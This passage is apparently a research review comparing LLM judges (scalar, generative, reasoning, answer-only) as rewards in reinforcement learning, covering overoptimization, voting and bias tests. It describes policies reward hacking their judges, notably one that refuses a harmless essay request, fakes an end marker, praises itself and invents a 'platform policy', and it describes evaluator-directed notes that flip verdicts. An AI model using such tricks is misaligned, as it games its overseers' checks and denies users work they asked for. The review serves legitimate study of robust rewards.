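| Policy before this training | 27.4 | 46.6 |
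| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Generative judge, letter probability | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Generative judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| The same, with majority votes | 41.3 | 59.8 |

The generative judge clearly beat the scalar model on both benchmarks when its verdicts were turned into rewards using win counts. When letter probabilities were used instead, it won on one benchmark and lost on the other. A baseline that converts verdicts poorly can therefore make a generative judge look no better than a scalar model.

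The generative judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations, which the scalar model never saw. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 written judgments per prompt, or 512 with majority votes, while the scalar model scores only eight responses. Wang and colleagues didn't try the obvious control of replacing the scalar model's scores with ranks. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run on a validation set, which shows how good each policy became but hides any later decline.

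In *Writing-Zero*, a study of Chinese writing tasks, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on a scalar reward model and another on a generative judge, which wrote its own principles and a critique before scoring two responses. Some of the scalar-trained policy's responses turned into gibberish early in training. On average, its responses were 45% longer than the other policy's, and the passages explaining how well the text met the request were seven times as long. The scalar-trained policy scored 2.83 on the researchers' evaluation model and the other scored 3.84, from a starting score of 1.23.

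Using the public benchmark WritingBench as the gold judge would have reversed this result, because it gave the scalar-trained policy 8.87 and the other policy 8.29, despite the gibberish. The evaluation model that ranked the policies the other way was also a scalar reward model, trained on preferences about responses to the test prompts. So a scalar reward model can detect this kind of failure, at least when no policy has trained against it. The failure also fits poorly with the idea that overoptimization comes from confusing excellent responses with great ones, because the scalar model used in training rewarded plainly bad text.

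However, Jia and colleagues changed more than the scorer. The scalar run used GRPO, while the generative run used a new algorithm that gives each response +1 or −1 depending on whether it beats a randomly chosen response from the same group. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 preferences of all kinds, and the generative judge on about 10,000 selected writing preferences. When both runs started from a policy that had already learned from example answers, the scores were much closer, at 3.69 and 3.93. In that comparison, human raters preferred the generative-trained policy on 28 prompts and the scalar-trained one on 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

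### A numerical head that reads a rubric

By contrast, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a better policy with their scorer, which outputs only numbers, than with a judge that writes its verdicts (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Xie and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a question, a response and one criterion, and asked whether the response met the criterion. They took the list of numbers for the last token from one layer, without having the model generate an answer. A small classifier called a probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the response meets the criterion. They trained only the probe, using 3,766 yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o. The reward is the average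 of these probabilities across the rubric's criteria, weighted by importance.

The probe has a numerical head like a scalar reward model, but it takes explicit criteria as input. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge needs to write its verdicts, but not whether it needs a rubric.

A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 0.232 on science questions from RaR-Science before training, with GPT-4o as the gold judge. Training with rewards from the probe raised the score to 0.643. Training with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter generative judge raised it to 0.594 and took about ten times as much judging time.

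That judge was a weak baseline, though. It was an answer-only judge, untrained for the task and prompted to output 0 or 1 without explanation. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the final policies, so the probe may have benefited from learning GPT-4o's particular preferences. The difference in scores is also uncertain. Xie and colleagues trained one policy per scorer and tested it on 100 prompts, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe, 0.523 to 0.662 for the judge).

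Results also varied with the probe's size, and the 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best policy of the four. A probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model as the generative judge trained a policy that scored 0.506, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the judge. This probe had been the most accurate of the four on fixed science responses, but late in training it gave almost every response a reward close to 1, which left GRPO with little training signal.

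The rewards also give some indication of how far each policy exploited its scorer. In a small sample from late in training, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe gave its policy's responses an average of 0.91, while GPT-4o gave the policy 0.64 on the test prompts. The corresponding scores were 0.71 and 0.59 for the generative judge's policy, and 1.00 and 0.51 for the largest probe's. One response from the policy trained on the largest probe repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o scored it 0. These comparisons are rough because the prompts differ, but they suggest that the probes overrated their policies more than the generative judge did. If so, the smaller probe trained the best policy even though it was easier to exploit than the generative judge.

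### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would build both scorers from the same base model, as Wang and colleagues did, and train the same policy on each with the same algorithm. It would also give both scorers the same information, which is harder because a scalar reward model can't directly use written explanations or a rubric. One solution would be to label the scalar model's training pairs with the rubric judge's verdicts. If the scalar model then trained an equally good policy, the benefit would come from the information in the criteria, and the judge would not need to apply them during training.

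Each scorer should get its best training recipe within a common compute budget, even if that means different numbers of passes through the data. *RLBFF* trains its scalar models for one pass and its generative models for three, and forcing either kind to match the other could weaken it. Compute for scoring should be matched too. If the generative judge writes 64 judgments per prompt, the scalar side could use the same compute for a larger model or for an ensemble like the one Coste and colleagues tested.

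The same gold judge should score both policies, and it should have no part in building either scorer. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the scalar models' training pairs and judged the results, and in the probe experiment GPT-4o was both teacher and grader. Human raters should check at least a sample, because WritingBench scored the gibberish so inaccurately. Both training runs should continue until the gold score falls, because comparing only the best checkpoints doesn't reveal which reward would have failed first.

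## Judges with and without reasoning, compared in training

Two experiments from 2026 trained policies on reasoning judges and on answer-only judges, and their results seem to disagree. In March, Liu and colleagues reported that policies trained on answer-only judges got worse, while policies trained on reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge. In October, Raychev and colleagues reported that answer-only judges usually trained the better policies. Both groups built their judges from Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with or without reasoning.

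### Answer-only judges on chat instructions

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It supplied scores from 0 to 9 for about 164,000 responses to a broad mix of chat instructions, with a chain of reasoning before each score. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The answer-only judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges went up to only 8 billion parameters because they cost more to run. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, a process called distillation, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

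1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

or −1 if they gave no valid score. A judge that misses by one point earns 0.99, and one that misses by three earns 0.89. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly, since 5 to 10% of their verdicts had been malformed before it.

Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) were then trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using these judges for the reward. The training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

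Most policies trained with answer-only judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. But by the end of training, every policy showed severe reward hacking when scored by the gold judge. Larger training judges generally delayed the hacking and led to a higher peak gold-judge score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with that judge.

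In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of judge size, using an answer key instead of a gold judge. Small policies were trained with answer-only judges that saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98 to 99% of wrong answers, while a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted about half. The accuracy of a policy with half a billion parameters fell from 33% to 9% under the smaller judge and stayed at 33% under the larger one.

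Even the larger judge did not make the policies detectably more accurate. Across twelve combinations of policy and judge, the average gain in accuracy never exceeded 4 percentage points. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that wrote out the sum before giving its verdict might have caught the error.

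### What the gold judge rewarded

When Liu and colleagues trained policies with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the gold score fell for policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, though it fell less than for policies trained with the answer-only judge of the same size.

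The fast rise came from an exploit. In one example, the task is to write at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 steps of training against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama model refuses, citing "platform policy", and offers to help with something else. It then writes a line that appears to mark the end of the response, followed by a comment that the response "correctly refused the task". Next, it invents a policy that forbids essays, personal development plans and answers about which habits to change, and it spends the rest of the output repeating that the request violates this policy. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected.

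The gold judge gave this refusal a 9, even though it had instructions to look for text written to win a high score and to rate such responses as very poor. In its reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real and concluded, "There's no adversarial content." The instructions also marked where the response began and ended, but the policy's own end marker made the praise look like a comment from someone else. The researchers rewrote the instructions to target this pattern and added rules to the system prompt, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

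The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. On 250 creative writing prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder questions, which use a stronger baseline, it scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not do as well. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are different models with different instructions, so the exploit does not depend on one prompt. But both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses.

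The rising gold score therefore does not mean that the reasoning judges were robust. The user asked for an essay on a harmless subject and got no essay, so a sound judge would have given the response a low score. The policy learned the exploit because the training judge scored such responses highly. The gold judge did the same, so the gold score kept rising instead of collapsing as it did for the answer-only judges, and comparing the two judges' scores could not reveal the problem.

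Liu and colleagues show that distillation made the training judges match gpt-oss-120b more closely, even on the unusual text that the policies produced late in training. That would be valuable if the gold judge were reliable. The essay example comes from step 1,100, so the slower improvement before step 700 may have been real, but the gold judge's scores alone are not enough to establish that.

### Giving the answer-only judge a rubric

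Liu and colleagues also tested whether written criteria could replace reasoning. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a numbered list of criteria. They gave this list to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, both when training it to score and when using it to train the policies.

The rubrics increased the judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3 model and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned one. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. But the policies trained on the judge with rubrics still hacked it, getting high rewards from it while scoring poorly with gpt-oss-120b.

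This result counts against the idea that criteria protect a reward just by telling the judge what to look for. It is a weaker test of rubric rewards in general, because the judge read the whole list and immediately gave one overall score. A verifier that checked each criterion separately, such as "contains at least 350 words", would probably have taken points off the refusal. The gold judge also wrote the criteria before seeing any of the policies' responses, so it could not tailor them to a particular exploit.

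### Answer-only judges on short stories

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It answered without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the labels directly. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for verdicts that matched the labels but gave them no reasoning to imitate.

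The researchers trained the policies with online DPO, a version of direct preference optimization in which the judge compares new pairs of responses from the current policy throughout training. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out. They saved stories every 10 steps for about 460 steps, had the gold judge compare them, and converted the results into Elo ratings like those in chess. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

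The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories. But in policy training, the policies trained with answer-only judges scored higher under the gold judge in seven of eight settings. The table shows their lead, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column uses the average of each policy's five best ratings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead at peak (Elo) | Lead in top-five average (Elo) |
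|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

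The average lead was 126 points at the peak, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons, and 107 points in the top-five average. For both measures, five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. But the intervals reflect only which comparisons between stories entered the ratings, not how much retraining the same policy would change the results, and each setting had only one run per kind of judge. If the two kinds were equally good, one or the other would win at least seven of eight independent settings about 7% of the time. These settings were not fully independent, since four used 4-billion-parameter judges.

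Policies trained on reasoning judges also fell further from their peak ratings, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained on answer-only judges. One comparison, which used a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge and a separate Elo scale, showed overoptimization against a reasoning judge. The policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972. Larger policies also peaked sooner when trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest were still close to their best at the end.

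The gold judge's preference for the answer-only policies may not reflect better writing. Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the policies' best snapshots on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The combined rate is 42 of 80, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7 to 63.1%), so these comparisons do not show which kind of judge is better.

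The audit suggests that the gold judge exaggerated the difference. The Elo leads in the table imply that the answer-only policies should have won about 69% of comparisons in the first setting and 82% in the second, or roughly 60 of 80 overall. Both percentages are above the audit's intervals for those settings. Part of the shortfall could come from inconsistent verdicts, which pull any result towards 50%, and the audit judge saw each pair in only one order. The audit judge is also an answer-only Qwen model, like the gold judge, so it may share some of the gold judge's preferences.

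The answer-only policy's stories also show signs of a formula. In the setting where both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of its stories at its peak had the same opening line. They also repeated lines more often than the stories from the policy trained on the reasoning judge. A person who read ten of the stories would notice the shared opening immediately, but a judge that compares two stories written for the same prompt can't detect repetition across prompts, so it doesn't penalize it.

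### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | Qwen3-32B, trained on reader votes, answer-only |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Tasks | Mixed chat instructions | Short stories |
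| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Judges that led to higher gold scores | Reasoning | Answer-only, in 7 of 8 settings |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the reasoning judges were trained. When Liu and colleagues skipped distillation and trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, policies hacked them much as they had hacked the answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues trained all the reasoning judges in their main comparison with GRPO alone, too. In both experiments, then, policies could exploit a reasoning judge that had learned only from the correctness of its verdicts. Only Liu and colleagues found a better kind of reasoning judge, because only they trained policies against one that had learned the gold judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues could not have built one, since their gold judge wrote no reasoning to imitate. The difference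 in training still does not explain why Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges did better than their reasoning judges.

A second possibility is that the better policies come from whichever training judge most resembles the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and the successful training judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered immediately, as did the judges that trained the better policies, and all of them came from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues suggest a version of this idea as an untested hypothesis, in which fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from when they judge unfamiliar text. The gold judge and the answer-only judges could then agree for reasons unrelated to what readers like.

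Other research on LLM judges makes the idea plausible. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the small model trained on their own text. The paper's measure of this bias, averaged over two benchmarks, was 24% for one small model and 28% for the other. For example, the bias would be 24% if each judge gave 62% of wins to the model trained on its own text and the other judge gave that model 38%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, however, the bias was close to zero. This support is indirect because the small models learned by imitating text, not from a judge's rewards.

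The subject matter may also play a part, because reasoning about a story could be less useful than reasoning about a math problem. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Reddit data, reports that a judge agreed with readers' votes 78% of the time when it answered immediately but only 72% after learning to imitate reasoning from GPT-4.1. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that judges do worse when their style of reasoning does not suit the task. But Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, which developed their own reasoning through GRPO, were more accurate on stories than the answer-only judges. If the subject matter explains why these reasoning judges failed in training, it must have made them less reliable specifically on the stories the policies wrote.

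LitBench also gives a reason to distrust a gold judge trained on votes. Fein and colleagues had one of their scalar reward models rank machine-written stories for 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to choose between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked story for each. People chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. That reward model was not the gold judge, but it was trained on the same kind of votes. Its agreement with people was much lower on machine-written stories than on human-written ones, even though no policy had trained against it.

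The remaining difference is the training algorithm. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO and GRPO gave comparable results, while *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that the choice among DPO on fresh responses, PPO and GRPO affected performance. Neither finding shows whether the algorithm affects which kind of judge works better. Using pairwise verdicts instead of scores does not seem to be enough on its own to change which kind works better, because Liu and colleagues saw the same advantage for reasoning judges when they used pairwise verdicts with GRPO.

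The amount of training may matter more than the algorithm. Raychev and colleagues trained each policy for about 460 steps, during which it wrote about 177,000 stories for the judge. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote at least 1.2 million responses over 1,200 steps, and their gold scores began to rise rapidly only more than halfway through training. The story-writing policies therefore had far fewer chances to discover a rare exploit as effective as the invented policy. A longer run might have changed the ranking, either because a policy found such an exploit or because the answer-only judges also began to fail badly.

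### An experiment that would separate them

The most useful experiment would change the gold judge while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could fine-tune two gold judges from one model on the same human preferences, one that reasons and one that answers immediately. Each would label the same pairs of responses. For each set of labels, they would then train four judges of equal size:

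- an answer-only judge
- a reasoning judge trained with GRPO alone
- a reasoning judge that first imitates the reasoning gold judge
- a reasoning judge that first imitates an unrelated model of similar ability

To learn from the answer-only gold judge's labels, the third judge could use only the examples on which both gold judges reached the same verdict. Liu and colleagues used a similar filter when they compared shorter and longer reasoning.

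Both gold judges would then score every policy. If resemblance explains the earlier results, answer-only judges should train the higher-scoring policies under the answer-only gold judge, and judges that imitate the reasoning gold judge should do so under that one. If good reasoning helps in itself, both judges that learned by imitation should train better policies under either gold judge. If only the judge that imitated the reasoning gold judge has an advantage, that would suggest copying rather than better judgment.

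That makes eight policies for one task and one algorithm. Covering both stories and chat instructions, with both online DPO and GRPO, would take 32 policies. Each should write the same number of responses, ideally over a million, because the invented-policy exploit became common so late in training.

LLM judges from different developers can make the same mistakes, so people would still need to read the results. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the policy then refused to name 98% of such capitals, although it could name them before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right. Adding more judges did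 not help, since most of the correct answers that one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of three judges from other developers. Policies trained with a majority vote of five judges still refused to name 85% of these capitals for one model and 95% for the other.

A human check can be fairly small. If readers truly preferred one policy's responses 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would be enough to detect that preference in four out of five studies. Raychev and colleagues' audit had 80 comparisons. Readers should also see several responses from the same policy together, so they can notice a shared opening line or a stock refusal.

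## Does more reasoning by the judge buy more resistance?

If reasoning makes a reward harder to exploit, more reasoning should make it harder still. A developer can use extra compute on judging by letting the judge reason for longer, running it several times on the same response and combining the verdicts, or using a larger judge. These methods correct different errors. A judge that reasons for longer may catch a mistake it would otherwise miss, while combining repeated verdicts only cancels errors that change from one run to the next.

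### Longer reasoning

In their experiments on chat instructions, Liu and colleagues varied how much their training judges reasoned. They ran the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning and scores from each setting. For the low and medium settings, they kept only examples on which the gold judge gave the same score as at high effort.

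| Effort | Average reasoning per verdict | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies learned to get high scores from the low-effort judge sooner than from the medium-effort one, and they hacked it more severely. Training with the medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the high-effort judge.

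"Stronger" here means a higher score from gpt-oss-120b. Because that model gave top scores to refusals that cited an invented policy, the failure at low effort is easier to trust than the success at high effort.

The filter also left the low-effort judge with less training data, about 125,000 examples compared with 165,000 for each of the others. It probably removed the harder cases, where a couple of sentences of reasoning led to a different score. Some of the low-effort judge's weakness may come from this difference in data rather than from its short reasoning.

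### Whose reasoning the judge learns

The judges that Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO alone also reasoned before scoring, but policies still hacked them. In contrast, policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had first imitated the gold judge's reasoning kept gaining gold score. Accuracy on fixed responses doesn't explain the difference, since the 4-billion-parameter judge had an agreement score of 85.9 with the gold judge, and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone scored 86.0.

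Liu and colleagues suggest that supervising the reasoning is critical. A judge trained only on correct scores can use any shortcut that predicts them, whereas one trained to imitate written reasoning also learns what to check. If this explanation is right, the judges that imitated reasoning really were more robust.

But they may also have learned the gold judge's blind spots. When reasoning about the refused essay, gpt-oss-120b took the invented policy as given and credited the refusal with a clear reason and an offer of alternatives. A judge that learned to reason this way would reward the same refusal, and the training judge did reward it. The choice of teacher also seems to matter. When Raychev and colleagues had their judge imitate a model other than the gold judge, its agreement with the gold judge improved only slightly.

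The two explanations are compatible. The imitating judges seem to have resisted tricks that gpt-oss-120b could detect and accepted one that it couldn't. GPT-4.1 also accepted that trick, although none of the judges had learned from its reasoning, so the weakness isn't unique to gpt-oss-120b. A judge trained by imitation could be a real improvement on an answer-only judge and still be no harder to fool than its teacher.

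### Planted cues

Researchers can test resistance more directly by adding a misleading sentence to a comparison and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with and without reasoning. When they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, the verdict stayed the same 86.6% of the time without reasoning and 91.8% with it. When they added an irrelevant remark about one answer's author, such as that the author volunteered at an animal shelter, the figures were 89.2% and 93.8%. When they padded the worse response, they were 73.9% and 83.5%. In each test, the verdict changed roughly two-fifths less often with reasoning.

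Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), however, concluded in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models are no more robust than others on preference data. They told judges, falsely, that most people preferred the worse of two responses. On one set of human preferences, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 73% to 37%, well below chance.

Their numbers support reasoning somewhat more strongly than that. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family as R1, fell from 70% to 25% on the same data. Across four preference datasets, V3 lost an average of 32.5 points, compared with 20.5 for R1. A reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 also lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of the four. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length either, lost only 7 points on average, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

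A second test suggests when reasoning helps. Wang, Lou and colleagues attached false expert support to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, with these losses in accuracy:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27 points | 3 points |
| Chemistry | 31 points | 13 points |
| History | 18 points | 17 points |
| Psychology | 12 points | 12 points |

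A judge can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and compare it with what the supposed expert claims. Answering a history question depends mostly on recall, so further reasoning gives the judge little to check the claim against. Writing and advice are probably more like history, so reasoning would protect least on the tasks that most need a model as the scorer. However, this is only one pair of models, and the reasoning version of Llama 3.3 lost more than the original, an average of 20 points compared with 14.

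Asking judges to reflect on their own bias had a similarly uneven effect. Under the false majority claim, reflection raised average accuracy on a preference dataset from 47% to 57%, while a prompt that warned against specific cues, including popular opinion, raised it to 66%. On chemistry questions, reflection raised accuracy from 50% to 58%, but the specific warning lowered it to 48%. The warning also requires the developer to know which cues to list, and a policy in training can find others.

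Text that only looks like reasoning can sway a judge. When Wang, Lou and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses, DeepSeek models chose the second one more often. This included V3, which is not a reasoning model, so the bias may come from the models' training data rather than from reasoning during the judgment.

Newer models resist simple cues much better, with or without reasoning. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ended the wrong response in each pair with a note addressed to the evaluator, then counted how many correct verdicts the note reversed. It reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with it, a difference too small to mean much. It reversed 77.3% of the verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, without reasoning. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which output probabilities for a set of answers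 without writing any text. The note reversed fewer than 5% of verdicts for five of them and between 17% and 49% for the other nine. A judge can therefore resist this kind of note without reasoning.

A fixed note is a weaker attack than a policy that can try a million responses and keep whatever works. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to resist prompt injection, but an 8-billion-parameter policy still found text that deceived it.

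*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes what makes such text effective. Its judges inspect a record of another agent's work before giving a verdict. A cue that stated a conclusion as fact swayed them far more than one that asked them to check for a problem, and a cue from a supposed domain expert swayed them most. The invented policy also presented a false claim as an established fact. Two other findings are more reassuring for training. Cues had about half as much effect inside the record as in the instructions, and a policy in training can write only in its own response. False claims of failure also usually did more damage than false claims of success, and such a policy would normally claim success.

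### Several verdicts from one judge

Liu, Wang and colleagues use voting with DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that writes its own principles. They run it several times on the same responses, shuffling their order each time, and add up each response's scores. With eight runs, a scale of 1 to 10 becomes 8 to 80, so ties are rarer. The runs also apply different principles, so a consideration missing from one may appear in another.

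Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a judge on a set of reward-model benchmarks. Its overall score was 67.9 with one run, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. An ordinary prompted judge gained less from eight runs, going from 67.0 to 67.6. The best result, 72.8, came from using a filter to discard the less trustworthy half of the 32 judgments before adding up the rest. The filter was a scalar reward model trained to predict whether a written judgment is correct. It could become another target for exploitation in policy training, but the researchers tested it only on fixed responses.

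Averaging works on noise. In the formula introduced earlier, a judge's score is the true quality of a response plus bias plus noise. Suppose one response deserves a 7 and another deserves a 5.5, and the noise in each verdict has a standard deviation of 2. Now suppose the weaker response falsely claims that its author checked every fact, and every run of the judge adds 2.5 points for this. Its expected score rises to 8. With normally distributed noise, the better response comes out ahead this often:

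| Verdicts averaged | No false claim | False claim in the weaker response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 36% |
| 8 | 93% | 16% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 2% |

Averaging verdicts makes the judge almost perfect when the false claim is absent. When the claim is present, a single noisy verdict favours the better response about a third of the time, and averaging makes the judge almost always wrong.

GRPO can make this worse. It divides each score by its group's standard deviation, so removing noise enlarges the advantages that come from quality and bias. If quality and bias together contribute a variance of 1, averaging 32 of these verdicts reduces the group's standard deviation from about 2.2 to 1.1. Each update then pushes the policy about twice as hard towards whatever the judge consistently rewards, whether that is quality or bias.

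Unlike averaging, taking a majority vote across runs makes exploits that usually fail work less often and exploits that usually work succeed more often. If each run accepts an exploit with a probability of 20%, a majority of nine runs will accept it only 2% of the time. If that probability is 70%, the majority will accept it 90% of the time.

Most of a judge's errors recur when it is sampled again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge repeatedly and measured the correlation between its errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. On LLMBar, a benchmark of adversarial comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By their formula, if a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of five verdicts would be right 84% of the time with independent errors, but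 only 70.6% at a correlation of 0.7 and 70.0% at 0.95. The smallest Qwen3 judge scored 46.3% with one verdict and 48.2% with five.

Raychev and colleagues also found that taking the majority of 5 or 16 reasoned verdicts helped only modestly on fixed stories, so they trained their policies without voting.

### Verdicts from different judges

Using different models helps more, but their errors overlap too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. The standard formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. At 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five votes. The most accurate judges had an error correlation of 0.56, which limits them to fewer than two votes. Mixing frontier models with open-weight ones gave the best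 majority vote among the combinations tested.

A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the most accurate single judge beat the majority vote because weaker judges that made similar errors outvoted it.

Combining different kinds of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 rubric ratings where Jev, a decision model that writes no text, was most confidently wrong. LLM judges gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts, when about half would have been expected. Human raters disagreed on many of these cases, which may explain some of the overlap, but it also appeared when the raters were unanimous.

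The results are no better when judges score unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses produced by attacks on language models, which can look quite different from the text developers use to validate judges. Even the average of several judges' scores didn't clearly track human assessments. Policies also drift towards unusual text during training, so a panel that performs well on ordinary responses may not protect a reward from exploitation for long.

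### A larger judge

A larger judge can correct errors that repeated sampling doesn't, because it may know something the smaller one doesn't, but the improvement depends on the task. Yang and colleagues found that moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68%, but barely changed it on a set of ordinary comparisons, from 78% to 77%. Stronger judges were also less biased, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places.

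On fixed comparisons, reasoning can make up for a good deal of model size. In Subramanian's tests on JudgeBench, where the judge must identify the correct response, Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it, while GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning. In Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge, reasoning raised average accuracy from 79% to 90% with about twice the compute, while combining several answer-only verdicts raised it to 80% with three times the compute.

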